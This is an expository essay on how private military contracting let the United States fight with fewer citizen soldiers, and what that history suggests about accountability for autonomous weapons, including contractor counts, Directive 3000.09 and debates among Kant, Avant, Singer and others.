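# What private military contracting reveals about wars fought without citizen soldiers

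## Citizen soldiers, private contractors and autonomous weapons

Private military contracting means paying firms and individuals to do military or security work in a war zone. The United States is the largest customer. *Military Contractors & the American Way of War* (Avant and de Nevers, 2011) reports that contractors made up more than half of the people the United States deployed in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2003 on. Many of them did work that would otherwise have fallen to citizen soldiers, meaning citizens who serve in their own state's armed forces as conscripts or volunteers.

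Autonomous weapons may take over more of that work. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Like private contractors, they let a government use force with fewer of its own soldiers in danger. Contracting has existed on its present scale for about three decades, and lawyers and political scientists have studied it closely, but the record of autonomous weapons that hunt people is only beginning.

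### How hired force came back

Mercenaries were common in Europe before democratic ideas spread there, the political scientist Deborah Avant wrote in a 2009 essay in The American Interest. Enlightenment ideas about a social contract between a state and its people then tied citizenship to military service. Democracies have differed over how much service to demand, but almost all have held that soldiers should be citizens. The United States has kept that principle while relying on volunteers since it ended the draft in 1973.

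The modern market took shape in the 1990s, partly for budget reasons. After the Cold War, the United States cut its uniformed forces, and the Pentagon, as part of a government-wide shift to contractors, began paying companies for work that soldiers had done. *Dead Contractors* (Schooner and Swan, 2012) quotes a Pentagon advisory panel's reminder that enlisted troops used to cut the grass and peel the potatoes. It also reports that federal spending on professional services rose from $137 billion in 1994 to $280 billion in 2009, in constant dollars.

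According to Avant, the industry also matured because the Clinton administration wanted to pursue humanitarian and peace-enforcement missions that it feared the public would not support. During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, for example, contractors supplied linguists and intelligence support, carried fuel inland from barges on the Adriatic and built three refugee camps, according to the legal scholar Laura Dickinson (2018) in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*. More contractors arrived after the bombing stopped to do construction, training and police work, so the United States could keep its share of the peacekeeping force to about 7,000 troops. Across the Balkans, contractors outnumbered soldiers by roughly three to two.

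The US government sometimes licensed American companies to sell military training directly to foreign governments, including those of Croatia and Nigeria, so that no American official had to take part. Avant calls this "foreign policy by proxy."

Supporters of outsourcing argue that it frees soldiers for the work only a government should do, meets surges in demand and costs less over time than a larger permanent force. Critics say that poor oversight wastes money and that contractors' conduct in Iraq and Afghanistan damaged the operations they were meant to support.

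### What contractors do and where they come from

In Washington, "contractor" can mean a company that holds a Pentagon contract or a person whom such a company hires for a particular task. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on contractors covers both uses and excludes soldiers, civil servants and political appointees. A company with a direct government contract, called a "prime," often hires subcontractors, so the fault for a shooting may lie with the guard, the guard's employer or the prime that hired that employer.

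Few of these firms resemble private armies. Avant compares them to body shops. They keep no standing force, but bid for contracts and then recruit from databases of people with the right skills. When a contract ends, the workers move to another company. Avant counted about 632 firms from many countries working in Iraq.

Central Command, the US headquarters for operations in the Middle East and neighboring regions, sorts contractors' jobs into base support, security, communications, construction, translation, logistics and maintenance, transportation, and training. Contractors have served meals, cut soldiers' hair, repaired weapons, guarded diplomats and interrogated detainees. They also help run drone missions. Armed guards attract most of the attention but made up only 10 to 20 percent of Pentagon contractors in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to researchers writing in The Conversation.

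Avant thinks a contracted cook belongs in the same category as an armed guard, at least where democratic politics is concerned. She points out that a soldier's death counts as a cost of the war whether the soldier was an infantryman or a supply sergeant. When a private company employs the worker instead, the public no longer sees that cost, whatever the job was. An article in The Conversation adds a practical reason to group them together. Drivers who take supplies to and from a base follow routines that insurgents can learn, often with less protection than a military unit would have.

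Most contractors are not Americans. In Avant's 2009 account, Americans were about 10 percent of the contractors working for the United States in Iraq. Britain, South Africa, Fiji, El Salvador and Nepal together supplied about 20 percent, and Iraqis about 70 percent. The Department of Defense (2021) census divides contractors into US citizens, local nationals, and "third-country nationals," who come from neither the United States nor the country where they work. Nationality has political consequences because a Nepali guard, for example, has no member of Congress to represent him, and his funeral is unlikely to be held in an American town.

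There is some detailed but narrow evidence about the Western minority of contractors. An article in The Conversation draws on obituaries and news articles about 238 contractors who died in Iraq between 2006 and 2016. Most were white men in their forties with long military experience who had taken up contracting as a second career. Many of the veterans were former officers, and about half had served in Special Forces. They came from parts of the United States and Britain with higher unemployment. A sample of the dead overrepresents dangerous jobs, as the researchers acknowledge, and most of these men worked in security. The sample also leaves out nearly everyone from poorer countries, where recruiters have hired former child soldiers from Sierra Leone and former guerrillas from Colombia.

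### How many there have been

Earlier American wars averaged about one contractor for every six troops. In Iraq and Afghanistan, contractors were often as numerous as troops and at times outnumbered them. The best-known counts are hard to compare because they cover different places and employers. For the years after the peak, the main source is the quarterly census that Central Command has published since 2008, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) used in a report on contractors in both countries.

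| Period | Contractors | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 190,000 | Iraq | The American Interest |
| Height of the two wars | more than 260,000 | All US government contractors, Iraq and Afghanistan | Dickinson |
| July–September 2018 | 49,451 | Pentagon contractors, Central Command area | Congressional Research Service |
| July–September 2021 | 20,417 | Pentagon contractors, Central Command area | Department of Defense |
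| January–March 2025 | 20,356 | Pentagon contractors, Central Command area | Congressional Research Service |

The 2021 figure was about 6,470 lower than the previous quarter's because the war in Afghanistan ended that August. The total was almost the same three and a half years later. It is under a tenth of the wartime peak, but the peak figure includes contractors for the whole government, while the census covers only the Pentagon's.

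These numbers cannot be used to calculate the current ratio of contractors to soldiers. In late 2017 the Pentagon stopped publishing how many troops it had in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and the Congressional Research Service reported in February 2026 that there was still no public count of government personnel to compare with the contractor census. The census also covers only Central Command. No equivalent exists for Africa, Latin America or Europe, and the same report raised the possibility of Congress asking for one, given recent American operations in Venezuela and Nigeria.

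A separate inventory estimates that the Pentagon's service contractors did the work of 400,620 full-time workers in fiscal year 2024. The estimate is based on hours of labor across four categories of services and omits some intelligence agencies. It measures the department's general dependence on contracted services, not the number of contractors in a war zone.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

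The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what the human operator does, with little regard to how advanced the machine is. If a person selects the target and the weapon steers itself there, as some guided missiles do, the weapon is semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop." If the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it, it is human-supervised, or "human on the loop." A weapon that needs no operator after activation is fully autonomous, or "human out of the loop."

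By this test, most drones are not autonomous weapons. A crew flies a Predator or Reaper remotely, and a person decides when it fires. Remote control takes the soldier out of danger, and full autonomy also removes the soldier's decision about the particular target.

No definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems has international agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as ones that search for, detect, identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention, so much depends on what counts as "meaningful." Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), counts mines among the oldest autonomous weapons, since pressure or a magnetic field sets them off and no human oversees them. Directive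 3000.09, however, excludes mines. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues for widening the category. It treats software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in itself, whatever drone or missile delivers the explosive.

### Which ones are in use

Militaries have had weapons with some autonomy for decades, mostly for defense. The US Navy's Phalanx gun detects and shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and its army counterpart, C-RAM, does the same to rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. More than thirty countries had such systems by 2018. They usually stand in fixed positions, in simple surroundings, and fire at objects rather than people. Incoming shells arrive so fast that an operator has at most a moment to accept or override the machine's choice.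 Israel's Harpy goes further by searching for enemy radar and diving into it.

Newer loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, are harder to classify as supervised or fully autonomous. Mako gives the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 as examples.

When Dickinson wrote in 2018, fully autonomous weapons looked as if they might be decades away, but they have already appeared in the war in Ukraine. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drone carried an experimental AI targeting system. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) draws on the same investigation and reports that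 experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. The drone's computer was a small Nvidia module that the company does not sell in Russia but that buyers can find through resale markets.

This account rests on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They also concluded that operators had sent the aircraft toward a particular place. That alone does not make it semi-autonomous, because the Pentagon's test is whether a person chose the target. Wreckage can show what hardware a drone carried, but it is much harder to tell from it who or what chose the target, which an investigator would need to know to assign blame.

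Ukraine uses similar technology. In a Radio Svoboda report whose Ukrainian headline translates roughly as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator," Vasyl Martyshchenko (2026) quotes a soldier who says the AI can spot a target a kilometer away, before the operator sees it.

The American position is more guarded than either side's practice in Ukraine. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports, but senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase the government has described as deliberately flexible. Senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development and again before its use in the field, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that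 review in cases of urgent military need. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command as a way to gather the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 planning memo sets October 1, 2027, as the command's start date.

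The command's approved mission is broader than its name, which suggests machines that choose their own targets. The mission is to bring the armed services and industry together to build affordable unmanned systems quickly, and to win "the cost exchange," which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Hegseth compared the drones to the English longbows that beat armored French troops at Agincourt in 1415. The mission statement does not distinguish remotely piloted drones from autonomous ones, so the command's growth will not show how many autonomous weapons the United States has. The statement also gives private companies a standing role in building and sustaining the new force.

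### Legal, political and public accountability

An accountability gap exists when serious harm is done and no person or body can be made to explain it, pay compensation or face punishment. Private contracting and autonomous weapons both raise the worry that such gaps will become more common, but people who share this worry often have different institutions in mind.

Legal accountability can mean a prosecutor charging a guard, a commander sending a soldier to a court-martial, or a victim suing a company. When contractors are accused, the difficulty has often been finding a court with authority over both the person and the act. Mako sees a different obstacle for autonomous weapons, because criminal law normally requires proof of a guilty mind. When a machine picks the wrong target, prosecutors have to look for that guilty mind among its programmers, operators and commanders.

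Political accountability depends on legislatures and voters, who can question a policy, refuse to fund it or remove the people responsible. Avant objects that a president needs approval from Congress to deploy soldiers but can send contractors without asking lawmakers or even telling them. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises a related issue because a new combatant command requires legislation, but the officials planning it wrote that the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

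Public knowledge means that people outside government can find out what happened, and on what scale. Private security companies are not legally required to publish information about their work or their staff, and the government often refuses requests for their contracts because these contain business secrets. Avant found that even the number of contractors killed in Iraq was known only through insurance claims. This secrecy also weakens courts and legislatures. A member of Congress cannot ask about a deployment that nobody has reported, and a victim's lawyer cannot prove a defect in targeting software if the design and training data are classified.

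One kind of accountability can exist without the others. In September 2007, guards from the company Blackwater shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. Years before any jury reached a verdict on the guards, newspapers had covered the killings heavily and members of Congress had proposed several bills to control contractors.

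## Three views of what contracting shows

After the shootings in Nisour Square, some people who studied military contracting concluded that it had weakened a restraint on the American government. Others thought the industry was badly supervised and that better rules could fix it. People in both groups have since applied their conclusions to drones and autonomous weapons, while a third group doubts that we can learn much about such weapons from the history of contractors.

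The lost-check view is that using force without citizen soldiers removes a restraint on governments, and that machines would remove more of it. The regulation view is that law, contracts and oversight can close the gaps that contractors left, and can do the same for machines. The weak-analogy view is that contractors and machines differ too much for the effects of one to predict the effects of the other. Some writers combine these views. Avant, for instance, has made one of the fullest cases that contractors weaken democratic control, but she also wants them licensed.

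### Kant on who bears the cost

The lost-check view goes back to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who asked in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) whether a republic, the form of government he thought most just, would also be the most peaceful. By a republic he meant a representative state in which the executive does not also make the laws. If such a state needs its citizens' consent to go to war, he reasoned, they will be very cautious, because they would have to fight, pay for the war out of their own resources, repair the damage and carry a debt afterward. A monarch gives up nothing, not even his hunting, his table or his country houses, so he can decide on war "as on a pleasure party" and leave the diplomats to find a justification.

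Kant's restraint on war works only if the people who decide to fight also bear the burdens. In his account of monarchy, the ruler decides and the subjects bear them. When a democracy hires foreigners for dangerous work, voters still decide through their representatives, but the foreigners take on much of the risk. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* quotes a passage in which Kant requires citizens to consent, through their representatives, to each particular declaration of war as well as to war in general.

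Danger is only one of the burdens of war that Kant lists. Contractors must be paid, so taxpayers still have a financial reason to hesitate, but Kant saw that borrowing could get around this. He wanted states to stop borrowing for their foreign quarrels because a loan gives a ruler money at once and delays repayment, and he thought rulers were already inclined to war. A government that borrows to pay foreign contractors spares its present voters both the danger and the immediate expense.

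Kant also objected to paid soldiers. He wanted states to abolish standing armies in time, partly because paying men to kill or be killed seemed to him to use them as "mere machines and tools." He made an exception for citizens who train voluntarily to defend their country. His complaint concerned the wrong done to the hired man. A government that used robots instead would avoid that wrong but could go to war just as easily. The passage also poses a problem for people who hold the lost-check view today. The American volunteer army is a paid standing army, so by Kant's standard the United States had given up part of the restraint before it hired any guards in Iraq.

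### Avant on democratic control

Avant, in The American Interest, argues that citizen service supports three features of democratic control: constitutional checks, openness about policy, and a public that feels the human toll of war and can withhold its consent. She thinks contractors weaken each of them.

The constitutional check depends on constituents, and soldiers have families and home towns represented in Congress. When the United States had a draft, she writes, voters were more likely to press their representatives to justify a war. Contractors take a job, can leave it at any time, and often have no connection to any congressional district. In early 2007, she adds, President George W. Bush's plan to send 20,000 more troops to Iraq set off a national debate, but almost nobody in politics had noticed the much larger increase in contractors there in the spring of 2004.

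In her view, legal limits on numbers do not solve the problem. If Congress caps troops, the president can add contractors, and if it caps contractors, companies can hire people from other countries. Companies did this in 2001 to get around limits on American personnel under Plan Colombia, a US aid program.

Contracting makes war less open to scrutiny. Many of the reports that Congress receives contain no data on individual contracts or companies, so members cannot judge the work. Avant suspects that many are content not to look into it, since few of their constituents know about contractors. She notes that politicians argued at length about bringing "our troops" home from Iraq but said nothing about the nearly equal number of contractors, even though withdrawing soldiers might create a need for more contractors.

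She blames the problem of consent on public ignorance rather than indifference. Her survey research found that many Americans felt as much anger or sadness over dead contractors as over dead soldiers, so she expects that a better-informed public would demand more of its leaders.

Policy analysts often count it as an advantage that contractors let a president respond to threats without first winning over the public. Avant agrees that they do, but considers this a danger. Scholars argue that democracies win more of their wars because they choose them carefully, and that care comes from the difficulty of acting. She expects less deliberation to lead to more military action, less prudence in choosing it, and less trust from other democracies. In *The Implications of Marketized Security for IR Theory* (2006), Avant had already proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that buying force on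 a market shifts power over its use and so changes how democracies behave. In *Private Security and Democracy* (2010), she and the political scientist Lee Sigelman used original data to compare contractors with soldiers on constitutionalism and other democratic attributes.

A restraint on war can also prevent wars that ought to be fought. Avant cites the weak international response to the Rwandan genocide and concedes that many people would excuse bypassing democratic procedures if contractors could help in such a case. But she argues that giving up those procedures loses more than it gains in the long run, and she would rather bring the industry under democratic control.

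### Singer on the choices leaders avoided

Singer (2007), in *Can't Win With 'Em, Can't Go To War Without 'Em*, a Brookings Institution policy paper, focuses on the decisions that contractors let leaders avoid. He starts with the Abrams Doctrine. When the United States moved to a volunteer force after Vietnam, General Creighton Abrams, the Army's chief of staff from 1972 to 1974, and other military leaders organized the force so that a major war would require calling up the National Guard and Reserves, part-time soldiers from communities all over the country. The country therefore could not fight such a war without involving the public. If an operation could not win enough support to survive the call-up, perhaps the country should not undertake it.

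The war in Iraq needed more people than the 135,000 troops originally planned. Sending more regular soldiers would have meant admitting that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had been wrong to dismiss General Eric Shinseki's warning that an occupation would need them. It would also have strained the war effort in Afghanistan. A full call-up of the Guard and Reserves would have caused an outcry before the 2004 election. Allies might have sent more troops in return for United Nations or NATO command, or for a delay to the invasion, but the administration wanted neither, and much of the world opposed the war anyway.

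Contractors filled the gap without these political consequences. Generals did not have to risk their careers by asking for more troops, and nobody protested when contractors deployed or died. He writes that policymakers came to regard contractors' deaths as almost a "positive externality," economists' term for a benefit to people outside a transaction.

Singer calls the industry an enabler of wars and rejects the idea that it plots them. He includes Congress among those it enables, since members can authorize and fund a commitment without asking many voters to serve in it. His argument depends on a guess about what the government would have done without contractors. If it would have called up the Guard and fought the same war, contractors spared some American families and changed little else. If it would have fought a smaller war, or none, contractors made it possible to fight the war on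 the scale it did.

### The price of war

Schooner, a professor of government contract law, and Swan, then a law student, put the argument in economic terms. When the price of something falls, buyers tend to choose more of it and less of costlier alternatives, which economists call the substitution effect. Schooner and Swan treat soldiers' deaths as the price of a war. They rely on casualty sensitivity, the fall in public support for a war as deaths on one's own side rise.

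Their reasoning has four steps. First, the public judges a war's human toll largely by the number of dead soldiers, the easiest figure to find. Second, contractors take over dangerous jobs, and some of them die where soldiers would have died. Third, the count of dead soldiers leaves out those deaths. Fourth, the war looks less deadly than it is, and the public supports more of it than it would if it knew the full toll. In debates about contractors and machines, "substitution" usually means the second step, using someone or something else for tasks that soldiers would otherwise do, and sometimes die doing.

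They write that nothing suggests senior military planners conspired to use contractors to lower the death rate among troops. This doesn't weaken their argument, because using contractors can have that effect without anyone intending it. It is also compatible with Singer's claim, since leaders can welcome an effect they did not plan.

Contractors' deaths might get little public attention because people do not know about them or do not much care. Schooner and Swan emphasize the lack of knowledge and ask for fuller disclosure. They also quote the legal scholar Jon Michaels, who suspects some indifference too, since Americans identify with their troops far more than with contractors. If Michaels is right, publishing the numbers would restore only part of the restraint.

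The death toll can mislead for reasons unrelated to contracting, because deaths can fall while the violence continues. Body armor and faster evacuation cut deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan to about a tenth of all injuries, which left more veterans alive with amputations, burns and brain damage. Schooner and Swan compare this with research suggesting that murder rates fell partly because emergency medicine improved. They also accept that casualties are only one influence on public support, alongside the stakes, the prospects of success and whether political leaders agree. Hiding casualties should therefore matter most in a war whose purpose the public already doubts.

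### From contractors to machines

People who hold the lost-check view extend these arguments to machines by asking which restraints would remain if a government could fight with almost none of its own people in danger.

Of the three views, Kant's needs the least adjustment. Contractors face danger in place of some citizens, and weapons that operate far from any soldier could spare nearly all citizens that danger. Citizens would still bear the taxes and debt, and the enemy could still strike back at them at home.

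Singer's *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (2012) applies the constitutional argument to unmanned weapons. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, and Singer thinks this division has kept the public bound to its wars. He complains that drones and cyberweapons have set a new standard, under which presidents need to seek approval only for operations that send people into harm's way (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Bad Predator?*, 2012). Avant complained that a president could enlarge a deployment with contractors and avoid a vote, whereas with unmanned weapons there may be no deployment to vote on.

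The public could learn even less about wars fought with drones than about wars fought with contractors. Researchers can count the insurance claims filed for dead contractors, and reporters can call their relatives, but neither source exists when a drone is destroyed.

Unmanned weapons could also let leaders avoid more of the choices that Singer described in Iraq. A president with enough of them has less need to call up reservists, bargain with allies or overrule a secretary of defense. The research institute CNAS (2012) quotes and responds to Singer's warning that politicians who escape the consequences of "the condolence letter" no longer treat war and peace as seriously.

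Replacing soldiers with machines changes Schooner and Swan's argument most. They objected that the public could not see contractors' deaths, but machines actually reduce deaths on the side that uses them, so a public that counts only its own dead has an accurate count of its losses. Someone who holds the lost-check view can reply that the hidden deaths are now on the other side, among people whom scholars usually leave out when they define casualty sensitivity. Otherwise, they must argue that a democracy needs to suffer in its wars, which is hard to tell a soldier's parents. Singer himself grants that the strongest appeal of unmanned systems is that they spare someone's son or daughter.

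Dickinson thinks remote warfare and contracting already work together. In *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, she reports that a single round-the-clock patrol by armed Predators or Reapers takes about 350 people, many of them contractors. The pilot works remotely, out of danger, and the official casualty count leaves out many of the others because they are contractors. She argues that this combination has made it politically easier for presidents to use force on their own authority, given them new legal arguments for it, and spread decisions about force among so many people that it is hard to tell who is responsible.

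### The case for regulation

Supporters of regulation accept much of this account of what went wrong, but they think the problems can be fixed. Minow, in *Outsourcing Power*, grants that contractors bring expertise quickly and can work almost anywhere, but worries that they escape both the public oversight that governs soldiers and officials and the market pressure that governs ordinary companies. A reformer can read this as a case for strengthening both. Avant and de Nevers call the record a "mixed bag" and say that getting the benefits without the risks will take careful management.

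Sullivan (2010) goes further in *Private Force / Public Goods*. He argues that critics should weigh contractors against governments' other national security options, and concludes that privatized force fits core constitutional and democratic principles and offers greater transparency. How transparent contractors seem depends largely on the alternative, since they look more secretive than an Army brigade but might look more open than a covert operation.

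Dickinson makes the most developed case for the contract itself as a tool of control. A government does not command a private company's employees as it commands soldiers, but it writes the terms on which the company gets paid. In her essay *Public Participation Private Contract*, she argues that officials can draft those terms to protect the values that public law protects, including human dignity and freedom from corruption. She also wants governments to use contract and trust law to increase transparency and give the public a way to restrain abuse. By participation she means a continuing exchange between the government and the governed that checks power, not a vote on every decision. Schooner and Swan endorse the idea, so people who hold either of the two views can support the same reform.

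Accreditation or licensing would take effect earlier, by deciding who may do the work. Avant proposes international standards for licensing individuals who do armed jobs or work in conflict zones, requiring at least training in the laws of war. She expects an American licensing system to influence the whole market because the United States is the largest customer.

Supporters can point to reforms the United States has already made. Gambone and McGarry write in *A Wolf By the Ears* that the early rules mostly dealt with punishing crimes. The rules gave little guidance on recruiting, training or daily conduct, and contract monitors had no good way to measure or correct a company's performance. Some firms in Iraq hired guards with little more than a handshake.

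Oversight of contractors changed in many ways. In 2006, before Nisour Square, Congress passed an amendment sponsored by Senator Lindsey Graham that extended military law to contractors in "contingency operations" such as Iraq. Military law had previously covered contractors only in declared wars. In December 2007, the State and Defense Departments agreed on common rules for armed contractors, including a shared database and common definitions of terms such as "imminent threat". A 2008 agreement with Iraq made the remaining companies subject to Iraqi law. In 2011, the State Department began to choose security firms by past performance, staffing and training. The law had earlier pushed it toward the lowest bid. The department's personal security specialists now needed more than 300 hours of approved training before going overseas. The department also hired federal employees to monitor the companies,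 a role that Gambone and McGarry compare to that of the military lawyers who accompany combat units.

They conclude that the government had closed many of the gaps between itself and the industry by the end of President Barack Obama's first term. McGarry worked for the State Department's Diplomatic Security Service, which depends on these contractors, and most of the evidence shows that rules were adopted, not that abuses were prevented. They openly acknowledge the limits, however. State and Defense kept separate systems for managing contracts, so they were slow to learn from each other. A bill to let American courts try contractors from every agency passed the House but failed in the Senate. Rules that satisfy officials in Washington can also have little effect in the field, where success may depend on a local guard who cannot read.

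The case for regulating autonomous weapons is similar. The lawyers Anderson, Reisner and Waxman call demands for an outright ban misguided. They would apply the existing law of armed conflict to the weapons and develop further rules and codes of conduct as the technology advances.

Governments can build some rules into an autonomous weapon's design, much as Dickinson would write them into a contract. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes Anderson and Waxman on the settings between full human control and full autonomy. A weapon might choose a target and then wait for permission to attack. A more advanced one might hold its fire when it estimates that the harm to bystanders would exceed a set level. Engineers can test such limits repeatedly before the weapon reaches a battlefield, which no company can do with a guard. A formal review like the one Directive 3000.09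 requires then identifies the senior official who decided to develop and field the weapon.

When a weapon kills the wrong people anyway, Dickinson recommends what she calls administrative accountability, in which the military or another agency investigates, disciplines individuals and changes its procedures. Such an inquiry does not have to prove criminal intent, which may be missing when a machine chose the target, and it can correct a whole organization as well as a person. She also expects that regular investigations would build up a group of officials who take the law of war seriously and spread that attitude. She cautions that all this depends on the bureaucracy being willing to investigate itself.

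That caveat applies to contractors too. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Mercenaries, Private Security, and the Civilian Cost of Outsourced Coercion* argues that current rules sort private forces by labels such as "mercenary" or "contractor" and neglect what governments hire them to do. States can therefore keep using deniable force while shifting the political risk. The governments that would have to tighten the rules are also the customers that benefit from the gap. Similarly, the Pentagon reviews its own autonomous weapons.

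### Why the comparison may fail

Someone who accepts all these claims about contractors may still doubt that they apply to weapons. Contractors have mostly done support work, and on the weak-analogy view that record cannot predict much about machines built to attack.

Avant's argument about the cook and the guard is one answer to this. She also disputes that the armed minority was far from combat. In *Private Military Companies and the Future of War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2006), she agrees that much of what these companies do is hard to call military, but says some of them in Iraq provided services nearly indistinguishable from an infantry soldier's.

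Contractors are also people with employers, careers and interests of their own, and they can quit. Their companies want to keep the contract and make a profit, which can conflict with the purpose of the war. Singer describes guards in Iraq who drove on the wrong side of the road, rammed cars and fired warning shots because their bosses judged them only on whether the client arrived safely. A weapon has no employer and no profit to protect, and it belongs to the force that fires it. If the problem with contractors was divided loyalty, machines should not have that problem.

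However, the guards' behavior does not fit that explanation perfectly. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, told an interviewer that the companies were doing exactly what the government had contracted them to do while hurting the war effort. Their instructions covered the client's safety but not that of the Iraqis on the road. A machine can go wrong in the same way if its designers leave something important out of its programming.

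Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, makes the most careful argument that ownership of the weapon settles who is responsible for it. He thinks part of the worry about accountability comes from imagining autonomous weapons as agents when they are tools. In his view, whoever launches one must, as with any other weapon, make sure as far as anyone can predict that it will act properly. Militaries can train operators to understand the weapon and to feel personally accountable for using it.

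Formal rules could back this up. Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of war crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Horowitz suggests that a commander could similarly answer for a robotic soldier. He acknowledges that this may be unfair if the machine malfunctions through no fault of the commander, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use only weapons they trust. He also mentions vicarious liability, which makes one party legally responsible for another's acts. Courts commonly apply it to employers and their employees, so even an argument for treating weapons as tools draws on the law on hired people.

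How well this works depends on the kind of weapon, and Horowitz distinguishes three levels. The first is the munition, such as a missile that looks for a certain type of radar. A person still decides to fire it at a target or group of targets, and Horowitz sees little difference from today's weapons. The second is the platform, a ship or aircraft that chooses targets and fires at them itself, such as a Reaper drone with software that lets it hunt for particular people once someone activates it. An accountability gap could open if the person who launches it does not understand the mission or the machine, though Horowitz thinks clear rules and training could prevent this. The third is the operational system, software that plans battles in place of commanders. He concedes that this would create a real risk that people would stop feeling responsible for the deaths that follow.

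Horowitz wrote when weapons of the second and third kinds hardly existed. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 does not fit neatly into any of his categories, because its operators apparently aimed it like a munition and its computer then selected the target, as a platform would.

Horowitz also asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard than other weapons. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and no individual was held accountable for the malfunction. He sees the case as a reminder that accidents with existing weapons already raise the same questions. A critic could see it as a warning that militaries tend to excuse people when a machine fails.

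His argument concerns responsibility for a particular attack, so it does less to answer the lost-check view, which concerns the decision to go to war. He also acknowledges the risk that such weapons will make unjust wars look costless to political leaders. Skeptics usually respond to that worry with history. The CNAS reply to Singer calls the past "far messier" than his picture of a public with deep bonds to its wars. Horowitz notes that people once feared artillery and manned aircraft would also make war too easy. If every weapon that kills from a distance weakens the restraint on going to war, contractors and autonomous machines may not be special cases.

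Some opponents of autonomous weapons reject the comparison with contractors because they think it makes machines look too good. A guard may feel pity and hold his fire when an enemy seems about to surrender. If he commits murder, a court can examine his motives and imprison him, which it can't do to a machine. Horowitz reports the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that justice cannot be delegated to automated processes, and the related claim that people have a right to be killed only by someone who chose to kill them. Horowitz doubts that death from a machine's bullet is less dignified than burning or bludgeoning, and points out that industrial war was impersonal long before robots. But if the opponents are right, the contractors' record is better than what we should expect from machines, because courts that had trouble punishing people would have more trouble when there is no person to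 charge.

### Where the three views divide

Four questions separate these positions, and evidence bears on each.

Schooner and Swan's argument holds only if Americans would have supported the wars less had they counted dead contractors along with dead soldiers. If people learned the numbers and did not mind, or if their support depended mainly on whether they expected to win, contractors removed less of a restraint than supporters of the lost-check view believe.

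Whether contractors prolonged the wars is a separate question, because governments sometimes continue unpopular wars and end popular ones. Singer's claim is about what leaders would have done without contractors. It is stronger if contractors arrived when troops were politically hard to send, and weaker if they accompanied troops whom leaders were willing to send anyway.

The case for regulation depends on whether legal reform closed the gaps in accountability. New statutes and longer training courses are some evidence that it did, but a skeptic will also want evidence that guards who killed civilians went to prison and that companies paid victims, without years of public scandal forcing these outcomes.

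How much machines resemble contractors may depend on the kind of accountability in question. Machines are much like contractors in letting a government fight with fewer of its own soldiers at risk, which is what matters to voters and Congress. To a prosecutor, however, it matters whether a person chose to kill, and in that respect a contractor is more like a soldier than like a machine.

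## Contractor deaths and public support for war

Schooner and Swan assume that Americans did not know how many contractors were dying in Iraq and Afghanistan, and would have supported the wars less if they had. There is good evidence that few people knew. It is harder to establish whether knowing would have reduced their support, and most of the evidence on this question comes from survey experiments.

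### How contractor deaths come to light

When an American soldier dies in a war, the Pentagon announces the death and adds it to a public database. There is no comparable system for contractors. The best figures on their deaths come from insurance claims under the Defense Base Act, a Second World War law that extends workers' compensation to people who work abroad on US government contracts. It covers foreign employees and subcontractors' staff as well as Americans. Employers have ten days to report a qualifying death to the Labor Department after learning of it, and the department keeps a running total of cases.

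Schooner and Swan compared these totals with the military's. By the end of 2011, the Labor Department had recorded 2,655 contractor deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, against 6,323 deaths among American troops. Contractors made up almost 30 percent of the dead. Their share rose from 4 percent in 2003 to 27 percent from 2004 to 2007, and to close to half in 2010 and 2011. A few companies lost far more people than the rest. L-3 Communications and its subsidiaries lost 373 employees, and the Supreme Group lost 241.

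In Iraq, contractor deaths overtook military deaths in 2009, as American combat troops were leaving. For Iraq and Afghanistan combined, they did so in the first half of 2010. Truthout's *This Year, Contractor Deaths Exceed Military Ones in Iraq and Afghanistan*, a reprint of a ProPublica analysis, counts more than 250 contractor deaths and 235 military deaths between January and June of that year. It was the first time this had happened in an American war, but it did not last. In the second half of 2010, more than 300 troops and 188 contractors died in Afghanistan.

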